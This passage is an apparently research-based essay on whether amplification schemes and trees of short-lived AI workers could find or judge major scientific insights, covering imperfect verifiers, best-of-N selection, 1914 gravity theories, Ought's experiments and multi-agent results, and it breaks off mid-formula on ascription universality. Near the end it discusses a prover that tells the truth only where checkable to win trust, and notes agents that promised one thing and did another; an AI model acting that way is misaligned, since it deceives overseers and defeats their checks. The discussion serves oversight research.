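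Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a searcher who makes N attempts and picks at random among those that the evaluator accepts:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. The second factor is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. The chance of success therefore can't exceed a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are right. In the example, this ceiling is 0.1%, and 3,000 attempts bring the chance of success to 95% of it.

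The evaluator in the example is still useful, because it narrows a million proposals to about a thousand. If an expert needs a month to study each one, a hundred experts could finish in ten months. Extra attempts raise the chance that the right idea is on the list, but the experts still have to tell it from a thousand wrong ideas that the evaluator mistakenly accepted.

Several weak checks can together be as reliable as one strong check if their mistakes are unrelated. Six such checks that each accept one wrong proposal in ten would together accept only one in a million. When the mistakes are related, the later checks add little. A check also becomes weaker when proposers know about it and design their proposals to pass. Physicists made sure their theories of gravity agreed with Newton's theory where it was known to work, so that test could remove careless theories but not serious rivals.

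### Measurements of imperfect judges

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far repeated attempts can improve accuracy on programming problems. They had language models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran the passing programs on a much larger set. Some failed because they mishandled inputs that the standard tests had left out, such as an empty list or a decimal number. Weaker models' passing programs failed this way more often. In many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's first program was more likely to be correct than a program by the weak model that had passed the standard tests.

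They also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. If the harm was four times the benefit of a right program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in this part of the study, even if attempts cost nothing. This is because the first few attempts solve the easy problems, which leaves later attempts for the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

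The models are old, but newer measurements agree about the ceiling. Iyengar measured a different quantity, the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the standard tests. On one set of problems, this share rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. That is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, because stronger models make fewer mistakes, even though their mistakes are harder to detect. Suppose a weak model gets 10% of its programs right and a strong one gets 90% right. At Iyengar's two rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with only 3% of the strong model's.

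The strong model's advantage here comes from its high success rate, which it would not have if it were searching for a leap. If it has the right idea once in a million attempts and 31% of its wrong ideas pass, about one in 310,000 accepted ideas is right. A better proposer may therefore need a better judge. For judges that give a score instead of a verdict, resetting the pass mark may be enough. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of a stronger model's wrong answers at a fixed mark. The difference disappeared once he set the mark so that 90% of each model's right answers passed.

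Language models that act as judges give much less information than a test suite. Iyengar used records of eight such models judging answers to 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so its approval less than doubled the odds that an answer was right. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, 23 approvals in a row would raise an idea's chance of being right from one in a million to about one in two. But the mistakes were related, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority verdict from nine calls instead of the verdict from one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%. On difficult science questions the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls raised the final success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

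Majority voting strengthens whatever most judges already believe, which is a problem for unfamiliar ideas. If each of nine judges has a 30% chance of accepting a correct but strange theory, a majority will accept it only about 10% of the time. A rare idea is even less likely to win when each proposal counts as a vote. In one experiment, a small model produced at least one right answer for 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

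### Choosing the highest score

Many systems generate N proposals, score each with a model trained to predict quality, and keep the one with the highest score, rather than accepting or rejecting each proposal. This method is called best-of-N, and its results can get worse as N grows. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is worthless but has some feature that earns it the top score. The chance that the system generates such a proposal, and so selects it, is 0.1% with ten attempts, 63% with 10,000, and 99% with 50,000.

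Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this can happen whenever the score is imperfect, and observed it on school mathematics problems. As N increased, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the predicted score kept climbing. They also proved a limit that applies to every method of selection. In the worst case, the quality of the chosen answer falls short of the ideal by at least

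¼ √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the average squared error of the score on the model's typical answers, and C measures how much more often an ideal answerer would give its answers than the model does. If the ideal answer is one that the model gives once in a million attempts, C is a million. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical scoring error of only 0.001 then allows a loss of 0.25. A scorer can be almost perfect on ordinary answers and still be useless on the rare one that matters, because ordinary answers provide so little information about it.

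Ved Sriraman and Adam Block (who also worked on the earlier paper) gave a more favourable analysis in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). They argued that average quality is often the wrong measure, since people usually train and test scorers by comparing pairs of answers. They instead considered how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and proved that best-of-N does as well as any method on this measure if N is well chosen. It still gets worse if N is too large.

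Both papers offer remedies that stop performance from falling as N grows by limiting how strongly selection can favour answers the model would rarely give. This makes sense for a chatbot, where a very unusual answer with a very high score is probably a mistake. But in a search for a scientific leap, the right answer is also very unusual, so the same limit would tend to discard it.

A score that works in one field may also fail in another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and scoring models. On mathematics problems, the answers it ranked highest were right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by judges' verdicts. On difficult science questions, its top-ranked answers were right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for answers chosen by a single judge's verdict. Iyengar could detect this failure because the correct answers were already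 known, which is not the case for an undiscovered theory.

### Theories of gravity in 1914

In 1914 a physicist could check whether a theory of gravity agreed with Newton's theory where gravity is weak, conserved energy and momentum, made inertial and gravitational mass equal, and matched astronomers' observations of Mercury. The table gives the results for Einstein and Grossmann's draft theory, Nordström's theory and the final theory, which did not yet exist. It also includes the bending of starlight by the sun, which nobody measured until 1919. Angles are in seconds of arc.

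| Check | Draft theory (1913) | Nordström (1913) | General relativity (1915) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Newton for weak gravity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conserves energy and momentum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes the two kinds of mass equal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mercury's extra motion per century (then estimated at 45 ± 5) | 18 | About −7 | 43 |
| Bending of starlight at the sun's edge | 0.83 | None | 1.7 |

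The minus sign means that Nordström's theory predicts that Mercury's orbit turns slightly in the wrong direction. The figure comes from putting the values that *Conformal transformations and Nordström's scalar theory of gravity* (2010) gives for the theory into the standard formula for such orbits.

The first three checks could not separate the draft theory from Nordström's, and both theories failed the fourth. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, concludes that nobody could have chosen between them on empirical grounds before 1915. Nordström's theory, though wrong, may even have done better on the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. According to Deruelle (2011), in *Nordström's scalar theory of gravity and the equivalence principle*, it is the only theory besides general relativity in which the equality holds for every form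 of energy, including gravitational energy.

Mercury's motion was the most informative check, and Einstein had made it in June 1913. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe about fifty surviving pages of calculations by Einstein and Besso. Einstein first got 1,821 seconds of arc per century, more than three times the whole motion that astronomers needed to explain, and wrote next to it that he had checked it independently. He had used a mass for the sun that was ten times too large, which made the result a hundred times too large because the formula squares the mass. Besso apparently found the mistake, and the corrected result was 18 seconds of arc per century.

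Einstein told nobody about this result and kept working on the theory. Janssen and Renn call this decision perfectly rational, although the philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should give up a theory that makes a false prediction. A real prediction of 1,800 would have refuted the theory, but 18 only left part of the anomaly unexplained, and something else might account for the rest. Einstein and Besso checked whether the sun's rotation could, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction.

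Weinstein adds that Einstein connected the Mercury result with another check, which tested whether the theory could treat the forces of rotation as gravity. Einstein had made several errors in that calculation, including a wrong sign, and they gave him the answer he wanted. Until he found those errors in 1915, he could hope that the Mercury result would also turn out to be correct.

In 1913, a judge who followed Popper's rule would have had to reject Newton's theory, Nordström's theory and Einstein's draft theory, leaving no candidates, while a more lenient judge would have kept all three.

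If someone had shown physicists the final theory in 1914, Mercury would have set it apart from these rivals. Mercury would have been a weaker test in a search through a large number of theories. Suppose a thousand wrong theories had passed the other checks, and their values for Mercury were spread evenly between −50 and 50. About a hundred would fall between 40 and 50 by luck and pass this check too. Theories with an adjustable number, such as Hall's change to Newton's exponent, could all be tuned to pass. The final theory had nothing to adjust, so its result deserved more weight than theirs.

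In his interview with Dwarkesh, Adam Brown made the related point that predicting an unknown number is more impressive than matching a known one. The bending of starlight by the Sun allowed such a prediction. If the 1914 expedition to the Crimea had succeeded and measured a deflection close to 1.7 arcseconds, the result would have contradicted both the draft theory and Nordström's theory, though the draft theory would have been closer. Physicists can learn from an experiment that all the available proposals are wrong, which they can't learn by ranking the proposals against one another.

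### Judging a theory before the data arrive

In a 1973 lecture, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory. It should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in suggesting new research. Kuhn did not think the list could settle disputes, because the qualities are vague and often conflict, and scientists who accept all five may weigh them differently. He gave the example of Copernicus's sun-centred system, which was at first no more accurate than the old one and conflicted with the accepted physics of falling bodies. It explained more simply why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but its calculations were just as laborious.

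Kuhn's list would probably have favoured the wrong theory of gravity in 1914. Einstein's draft theory was somewhat more accurate, since it at least predicted that Mercury's orbit would rotate in the right direction. Nordström's theory fitted special relativity better and was simpler, with one number at each point instead of ten. *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012) reports that Einstein conceded in January 1914 that Nordström's theory was more natural, but he still trusted his own. Einstein's draft proved far more fruitful, but nobody could have known that then.

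Mathematical elegance gave no better guidance. In 1914 Einstein and the physicist Adriaan Fokker derived Nordström's theory from equations that hold in all coordinate systems, with one extra assumption. So the wrong theory had a form that Einstein wanted for his own theory but had not yet achieved. An editorial note in the Einstein Papers, the scholarly edition of his work, describes the derivation.

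Einstein's opinion of mathematical elegance depended on how well it had worked the last time he relied on it. In 1912 he thought that a love of beautiful formulas had misled Max Abraham. In 1933 he told an Oxford audience that nature is built on the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas. Norton traces the change to November 1915, when following the mathematics had quickly led Einstein to the right equations. He then relied on mathematical simplicity in his search for a theory uniting gravity with electromagnetism, but never found one.

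### Whether judging takes the same insight as inventing

Checking a new framework would be as hard as finding it if recognising its value took the same insight as inventing it. Kuhn's earlier work gives some reason to think that recognition does take this insight. He argued that supporters of rival frameworks disagree about which problems matter, so each side finds its own arguments convincing. In 1907 most physicists didn't think the equality of inertial and gravitational mass needed explaining. Someone who didn't share Einstein's view that it mattered would have had little reason to value a theory for explaining it.

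Einstein seems to have held a similar view. In a 1952 letter to the physicist Max Born, which Janssen and Renn quote, he complained that people "are mostly deaf to the strongest arguments" and wrote that his equations would be convincing even if none of the three classic tests had succeeded. He thought their real merit was that they removed the privileged frames of reference that affect everything without being affected.

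However, Einstein's years with the draft theory suggest that insight and judgment are separate abilities. When Levi-Civita objected to the theory in the spring of 1915, Einstein told him that thinking about the objections had made him even more certain it was correct. His later certainty about the final theory was justified, but by something other than the feeling itself, because he had felt much the same about the draft.

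People who had not been able to invent the theory could still check it. In December 1914 the Dutch physicist Johannes Droste reported that the draft theory gave only 18 seconds of arc for Mercury, which the astronomer Willem de Sitter had calculated from equations of motion derived by the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. Einstein and Besso had found the same figure but kept it to themselves. None of the other three had needed to come up with Einstein's idea of a falling man to reach it. About a month after Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with the final theory, Karl Schwarzschild sent him an exact solution for a single mass, where Einstein had managed only an approximation. Physicists then accepted general relativity largely because of Mercury and the eclipse, without repeating Einstein's eight years of work.

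Teaching provides further evidence that understanding an idea can take far less time than finding it. Brown says that students on his ten-week course come to understand general relativity better than Einstein did in ten years. But the students start from a century of improved explanations and know that the theory is right. A judge with a thousand unfamiliar manuscripts would have neither advantage.

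De Sitter and Schwarzschild were among the best in their fields, and they spent weeks on a theory by someone whose earlier work had earned their attention. Their example shows that experts can judge an idea they didn't come up with, but not that workers with fifteen minutes each could do the same. They calculated what the theories predicted, which is the easier part of judging. Deciding which theory to believe still required an observation for which the theories predicted different results.

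In some fields, no such observation is likely soon. Brown gives the example of string theory, which aims to unite gravity with quantum mechanics. Testing it directly might require a particle collider the size of a galaxy. Until then, physicists can only ask whether a theory is consistent, whether it agrees with known physics in the right limits, and perhaps whether it is beautiful. Brown thinks this can lead to the truth only if very few theories are consistent. For gravity, consistency and the known limits did not single out one theory. Nordström's theory passes both tests, but physicists reject it today because its predictions for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight are wrong.

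## Splitting a hard problem among workers who each see a small part

The search argument relies on finding one worker who happens to have the whole insight. A bolder defence of amplification is that many workers could produce the insight in small pieces, much as Ought's workers multiplied 351 by 5019, so nobody would need to have the whole idea at once. But each worker would have to understand enough of the earlier work to add to it, and fifteen minutes may be too short for that.

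### Lives too short to catch up

*Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines people with this problem. A king's messenger asks the guild of alchemists to save the king's dying son, but they refuse to spare even a few seconds. They are trying to make an elixir of immortality, which takes more knowledge than anyone can acquire in a lifetime. Each alchemist spends almost his whole life learning what his predecessors discovered and has only his last hours for research.

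The guild's spokesman explains the difficulty with an imaginary kind of architecture that nobody can add to without first mastering all of it. Students learn ten times as fast as masters discover, and everyone has 70 years for learning and research. The first architect discovers 70 years' worth of knowledge. The second learns this in seven years and adds 63 years' worth, for a total of 133. The third spends 13.3 years learning and 56.7 on research, which brings the total to about 190. (The story mistakenly gives 200.) The fiftieth has about five months left for research, and the hundredth has about a day. The total approaches 700 years' worth but never reaches it.

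A worker who lives L days and spends c days catching up has L − c days left for new work. If workers learn r times as fast as their predecessors discovered, catching up takes a whole lifetime once the accumulated knowledge amounts to r × L days of discovery, and progress stops. The number of workers doesn't affect this limit. In the story, the first 22 architects get 90% of the way to the limit, and a million more could add only the remaining 10%.

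| Time each worker has | Limit if learning is 10 times as fast as discovery | Limit if it is 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.5 hours of discovery | 12.5 hours |
| One week | 10 weeks | About a year |
| 70 years | 700 years | 3,500 years |

Learning general relativity is plausibly about fifty times faster than discovering it, given Adam Brown's remark that his students understand it better after ten weeks than Einstein did after ten years. At that rate, catching up with Einstein's eight years of work would take about eight weeks. A worker with one week would run out of time before finishing, and a worker with fifteen minutes would barely have started.

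The story came up in the discussion beneath *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. The doubter thought that 100,000 scientists with a week each could match one scientist with a year, but cited the story to explain why scientists with ten minutes each could not match one with a week. The doubter guessed that a worker with a week might need only a day or two to absorb decades or even centuries of other people's reasoning. Workers would then have to learn ideas thousands of times as fast as others discovered them, which is far faster than Brown's students manage. The guess is more believable if each worker needs only a small part of what the others have found.

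The guild's spokesman admits that real architecture works this way, since one architect can work on walls while another works on windows. If a field has ten branches that people can master separately, the limit rises from 700 years' worth of knowledge to 7,000. Somebody still has to connect the branches. One reader of the story suggested using scholars who each know two branches, and noted that their number would grow with the square of the number of branches, since ten branches make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500.

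The story also considers editors, who rewrite the masters' books so that students can learn from them twice as fast. This would double the limit to 1,400 years' worth. But editors can only rewrite what they understand, so they need most of a lifetime to reach the difficult parts, and learning to edit well also takes years.

Ricci and Levi-Civita developed the mathematics of curvature without thinking about gravity, and Einstein used it in general relativity without mastering the rest of geometry. But he had to know a lot about gravity and something about geometry to see that the two belonged together, and nobody had told him beforehand which fields to connect.

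### What the notes leave out

Notes help a new worker catch up faster only if they contain what the earlier worker knew. Another participant in the 2018 discussion doubted that notes could capture this for creative work, because someone searching for a solution has a "wide" state: she keeps track of where she is, where she has already looked and what she concluded about where to look next.

Sometimes a wide state fits on a page. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best use of limited resources, keeps everything it needs in one table of numbers, so a worker could carry out one step and hand the table to someone new. The participant expected scientific and engineering problems to be different. A scientist might need a week to understand everything done so far and then leave before she could add anything, and her replacement would spend the next week the same way.

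The participant's other example was a search through the possible continuations of a game. A tree of workers can divide this search, with each worker examining one line of play and reporting to the worker above. This is enough if the lines are independent. But a weakness that one worker finds in the opponent's position may matter in many other lines, and HCH has no links for passing that finding directly to the workers examining them.

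Christiano answered that the state could be spread over many workers, though he called it an open question whether this would work. His example was a theory that reality is the only thing that satisfies two constraints, A and B. One worker could be responsible for A and another for B, while their colleagues refer to the theory by a pointer. Ought illustrates pointers with a worker who has to summarise a book but sees only the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

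He also addressed the lack of links between branches by letting a worker who needs something from another branch have that whole branch's work redone. This would be very wasteful in a real organisation, but here the latest model does the whole branch's work.

Working out a branch again helps only if the worker knows which branch to ask about. Suppose a project has produced a thousand findings, and two of them together would solve the problem. Checking every pair, at fifteen minutes each, would take about 125,000 hours, or some 60 working years, which a large tree of workers could manage. But there are 166 million combinations of three findings, and more than eight trillion of five. If the solution needs that many, someone has to guess which combinations are worth trying, and a scientist who has all the findings in her head can guess much better than a worker who has seen two of them.

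In his 1915 race with Einstein, Hilbert must have got most of what he needed from lectures and papers, which counts against the idea that the important part of a discovery stays in one person's head. But few workers would have Hilbert's ability, and even he had months to absorb the material.

### Calculus as a test case

Christiano answered Yudkowsky's challenge about calculus by arguing that workers can divide up anything people can formalise, because they can pass the formal expressions to one another. In his view, intuition only helps people get more quickly to results they could reach by applying the formal rules.

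For example, the problem might be to find the rate of change of x² sin x. One worker sees that the expression is a product and looks up the rule for products, which requires the rate of change of each factor. She asks a second worker about x² and gets 2x, and asks a third about sin x and gets cos x. She then uses the rule to combine their replies into 2x sin x + x² cos x, without any of the three having to know what a rate of change is.

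This is a good answer to whether short-lived workers could use calculus, but Yudkowsky had asked whether they could invent it, starting without the rules. Newton and Leibniz had to come up with the rules before anyone could divide up the work of applying them, and mathematicians didn't properly justify them until the nineteenth century. Similarly, a tree of workers could probably have carried out Droste's calculation for Mercury once somebody had supplied the equations for gravity.

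Christiano had set himself an equally hard problem in 2016. He imagined workers who each live for one day, have never studied calculus, and have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. A day may be too short for any of them to learn the theory, whatever the others tell them. The understanding would then have to be spread across many workers, who would still need to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He thought this sounded hard and did not offer a solution.

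He also conceded that workers who only manipulate symbols according to the formal rules they are given may not notice if the theory they are running does something besides predict, such as pursue a harmful goal. Other workers would need to examine the theory, and that work would also have to be split into small parts.

### Skills that stay with their owner

The story's spokesman asks the messenger, a soldier who knows Caesar's histories almost by heart, whether he is as good a general as Caesar. The messenger is not, because Caesar could see on a battlefield which lines were about to break, and could not write that ability down. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often takes part in these debates, turned this kind of worry into an argument that some skills cannot be split among workers.

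In a simplified, exact version of the argument, a person's brain holds a yes-or-no answer for every possible string of ones and zeros, and the answers follow no pattern. The only way to get an answer is to read her the whole string, at one digit per second. A copy of her that lives for fifteen minutes can hear at most 900 digits. No number of such copies can work out her answer to a string of 901 digits, because her answers to shorter strings reveal nothing about it.

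Real skills may be a little like this. A physicist's sense of which theories are promising comes from years of training and may work only when she has the whole theory in mind. If so, workers who each see one piece of the theory could not use that sense. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan's feel for formulas may have worked the same way.

Christiano accepted the argument but thought that amplification could do without such skills. He argued that the system can regather any facts about the world that a skill rests on, as it must for any new subject, and that the workers can redo any reasoning behind it. He thought the important question was whether people who had never trained in the skill could still reach any level of ability when organised into a large enough tree, and he did not claim to know that they could.

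In an earlier discussion of the same case, he says the loss wouldn't matter if the answers in the person's head were random, since any other random answers would do equally well. But if they are about how to predict or act effectively, an AI system that has them may outcompete one that doesn't. A sense of which theories are worth pursuing is the second kind of answer. Rebuilding that sense from scratch could mean repeating a large part of a physicist's education in fifteen-minute pieces.

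The argument is weaker when the workers are language models. Every copy starts with the skills the model learned in training. It can also read in minutes what would take a person days, so a short life limits it less. But a copy that receives only one piece of a theory is in the same position as the copy who hears only 900 digits.

### The evidence from companies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, argued in 2022 that anyone who has worked at a company knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. In his view, most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and bureaucracies fail anyway because coordination is hard and there are few good ways to divide a task.

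One of Wentworth's examples was a business owner who asks a lawyer to draw up a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants, and the owner doesn't know what the law allows. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to get a much better one. People have had good reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he thought they still had no general solution.

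His critics pointed out that companies achieve things that individuals can't. One noted that nearly all start-ups sold or taken public for over $100 million have more than a hundred employees. Wentworth answered that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had thirteen employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also clarified the kind of problem-splitting he was denying, in which a group gets as much done as an individual would while no member does a very large part of the work. A hundred people can always match one person by letting one of them do everything, but that wouldn't help amplification.

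Wentworth agreed that some problems can be split in his sense, since assembly lines exist. But he worried that amplification needs to split nearly every problem it meets, because a single indivisible part may prevent the whole problem from being solved. If each part has a 1% chance of being indivisible, a project with 100 parts has a 37% chance of containing no indivisible parts, and a project with 500 parts has less than a 1% chance. A project that does contain one may still succeed, because workers could often find another route around it.

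Wei Dai, who was himself sceptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth was drawing too much from human institutions. Members of a company have different interests, and economists' explanations of why firms have hierarchies and why some useful trades never happen depend on such differences. Without them, most of the waste in those models would disappear. Copies of one person have much less to disagree about, and a tree with unlimited labour can devote a great deal of it to coordination.

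Wentworth replied that the start-ups he had worked at had about twenty people who were broadly on the same side, yet still had plenty of coordination problems. Finding out what matters to a colleague, or whose work caused a mistake, is laborious even if everyone is honest. Another participant described a shared house whose residents spent hours each week early in the pandemic negotiating what they could do. They trusted one another, but putting a price on risk helped them understand one another's needs. They got on much better after they agreed that each would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection.

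Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that a tree of AI workers could prepare far better than a company can, because designing a detailed way of working together and teaching it to one model takes the same effort whether the model will have ten copies or ten billion. Wentworth accepted this argument and said researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. He was less impressed by the suggestion that a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers might have strategies that no human organisation has, because organisations mostly seem to get worse as they grow.

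Wei Dai's objection weakens the comparison with large bureaucracies, where rivalry and self-protection explain a good deal. It does less to answer an engineer in the same discussion, who had been on many teams of about ten people that designed things no member could have designed alone. But they had to explain their work to one another constantly, until everyone understood most of the project. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change an algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem disappeared when somebody realised that the customer needed something slightly different. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed completely. The need for each person to understand most of the project comes from the problem itself, so it would remain even if all ten engineers were copies of one person.

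### Ought's experiments

Yudkowsky doubted that people of below-average intelligence who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel, however many there were. Christiano suggested running the experiment. He thought that people with some training could learn to break even tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces, without acting as mere components in a machine, and he expected good demonstrations of this within a year or two. When a reader asked two years later whether there had been any, Christiano answered, "I think not." He said progress had been much slower than he had hoped, though he was content with what people had achieved on easier questions about physics.

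Around 2019, Ought had programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. The first programmer worked on a puzzle for a few minutes and wrote down her thoughts in a shared document. The next continued from those notes for the same length of time, then passed the document on.

According to one participant, whose account Wentworth reported, people spent most of their time catching up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the entire puzzle in a single turn. The catching-up time c had grown to nearly all of L, and the successes did not count as splitting in Wentworth's sense.

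Shah had predicted much of this before anyone played. One puzzle would have taken him about five hours alone, and he expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long, or over 1,500 people with ten minutes each. He thought the relay would probably never succeed unless one of them could solve the puzzle outright. For a puzzle that takes 45 minutes, he thought it plausible that the fifth person would ignore the first four and find the answer. He drew a milder conclusion than Wentworth because he believed Ought had deliberately chosen a very hard test and that the relay would have gone better with thirty minutes per person.

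The programmers had to work out how to divide the puzzles as they went along. Ought's next experiments removed that difficulty. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues (2020) wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews and broke each into steps. Each participant judged one step and saw neither the review nor the other steps. The group accepted a claim if every step of its argument passed.

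This method exposed some of the false claims, because the arguments for them contained steps that looked implausible even in isolation. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps. The problem gets worse as arguments get longer. If people wrongly reject 10% of valid steps, they will accept a sound five-step argument 59% of the time and a sound twenty-step argument 12% of the time.

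### A million steps without a mistake

Ought noted that a larger tree has more places to go wrong, so a system that amplifies ability must also amplify reliability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a system can complete a million steps without an error when the steps are simple.

Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh copy of a small language model for every move. Each copy received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. It returned its move and the new position, and both went to the next copy.

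A model that makes one mistake in 500 moves would make about 2,100 in a task of 1,048,575 moves and have practically no chance of finishing. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had several copies vote on each move and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. They also threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because a confused model often produces such replies. If the remaining mistakes are independent, voting cuts the mistake rate from one in 500 to about one in 120 million, which gives the whole run a 99% chance of having none. The system completed every move correctly.

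This result shows that errors don't have to pile up in a very long chain of small tasks. It doesn't show whether workers can find such a chain themselves, because their instructions included a known rule: move the smallest disk one peg round in a fixed direction, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. To continue, a worker needs only the position of the 20 disks and the last move. Voting helps here because the right move is by far the most common answer. It would not help in the same way with a scientific leap, which begins as an answer that hardly anyone gives.

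### When several agents do better than one

Companies have since built systems in which language models divide up open-ended work themselves. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Anthropic's system for answering questions by searching the web. A lead model plans the work and has several others search at the same time. On the company's own tests, the system did 90% better than the lead model working alone. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The group found the answers by splitting up the list, while the single model got stuck doing slow searches one after another.

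The lead model chose how to divide that question, but the division was obvious because each company is a separate search, like each neighbourhood in the house buyer's comparison. The system also used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat, so part of its advantage came from doing more work. Anthropic reported that the approach suits tasks with many independent parts and works poorly when all the agents need the same background or depend heavily on one another's results.

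Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and groups the same budget. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a group. On financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a company separately, a group with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. Another task, based on the game Minecraft, involved planning how to combine materials to make objects, where each step changes what is available for the next. On that task, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

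They also found that groups tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task's problems. Single agents solve far fewer than 45% of problems that call for a leap, but the Minecraft results suggest that groups help only if the parts of a problem are also separable. Einstein's path from the falling man to curved geometry looks more like the crafting task, because most of its steps changed what the next one had to be. They also measured how mistakes spread, and found that errors grew 17-fold when agents worked without checking one another and about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed their work.

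Some of the advantage of groups comes from the plan rather than from separate workers. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compared groups built from one language model with a single copy that played all the roles in turn and remembered the whole conversation. Across seven sets of tasks, the single copy did as well as the groups, at lower cost. For amplification, this is mildly encouraging about using plans but discouraging about limiting each worker to a small part of the problem, since the single copy saw everything and did no worse.

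Even when a problem is divided well in advance, workers can need to tell one another more than they manage to. In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues gave pairs of AI agents more than 600 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, and the two could exchange messages as they worked. The researchers chose features that a programmer could write separately but that might clash in the finished program. The pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent writing both features. Their messages were often vague or late, and agents sometimes promised one thing and did another. They also misjudged what their partners were doing, even when the partners had told them.

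## Whether an overseer built from small tasks can judge ideas it could not have had

The search argument requires small workers to judge an insight, but not to produce one. Its fourth premise is that they can split the judging into small tasks without being fooled by misleading proposals. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu tested this idea using the case of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who recorded nearly 3,900 results in a short life and often could not say where they came from. Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them correct.

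A friend once read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. What are n and x? A worker can easily check that n = 288 and x = 204 solve it, because both sides add up to 20,706. Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solves the puzzle for streets of every length.

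A worker can check this too. The two sides match when

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

so (2n + 1)/2x must be very close to √2. The continued fraction for √2, cut off at successive points, gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second one is a solution, and the last gives n = 288 and x = 204. None of these steps explains why Ramanujan thought of a continued fraction. He said that he knew the answer was one as soon as he heard the problem, asked himself which one, and then it came to him.

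Zhu accepted that explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but he saw no reason to think they could reproduce the intuitions behind them. This may not matter for a theorem, since a judge with a proof doesn't need to know how anyone found it. It matters more when an AI theorem prover that works as Ramanujan did also offers opinions nobody can yet prove.

Christiano answered that an overseer may trust an intuition simply because it works. If 1,000 of the prover's claims have been checked and all were true, its error rate on similar claims is probably below three in a thousand. But the record would look the same if the prover told the truth only where people could check, in order to gain their trust where they couldn't. To rule that out, the overseer has to know what is going on inside the prover.

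### Knowing everything the other system knows

Christiano called the full requirement ascription universality. An overseer has this property if, for any computation up to a certain size, it knows at least as much as anyone could reasonably say the computation knows. The word "ascription" is there because computations don't come with a list of beliefs. We can ask the overseer what it believes, but we have to ascribe beliefs to an image classifier, for example by saying it believes that a picture contains the curve of a dog's ear.

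Epistemic dominance is the same relation between an overseer and one particular computation. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of rain at 30% and the computation puts it at 80%. If the overseer dominates, an observer who hears both figures should also say 30%. If she would move towards 80%, the computation must know something that the overseer doesn't. More exactly, the overseer dominates if

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

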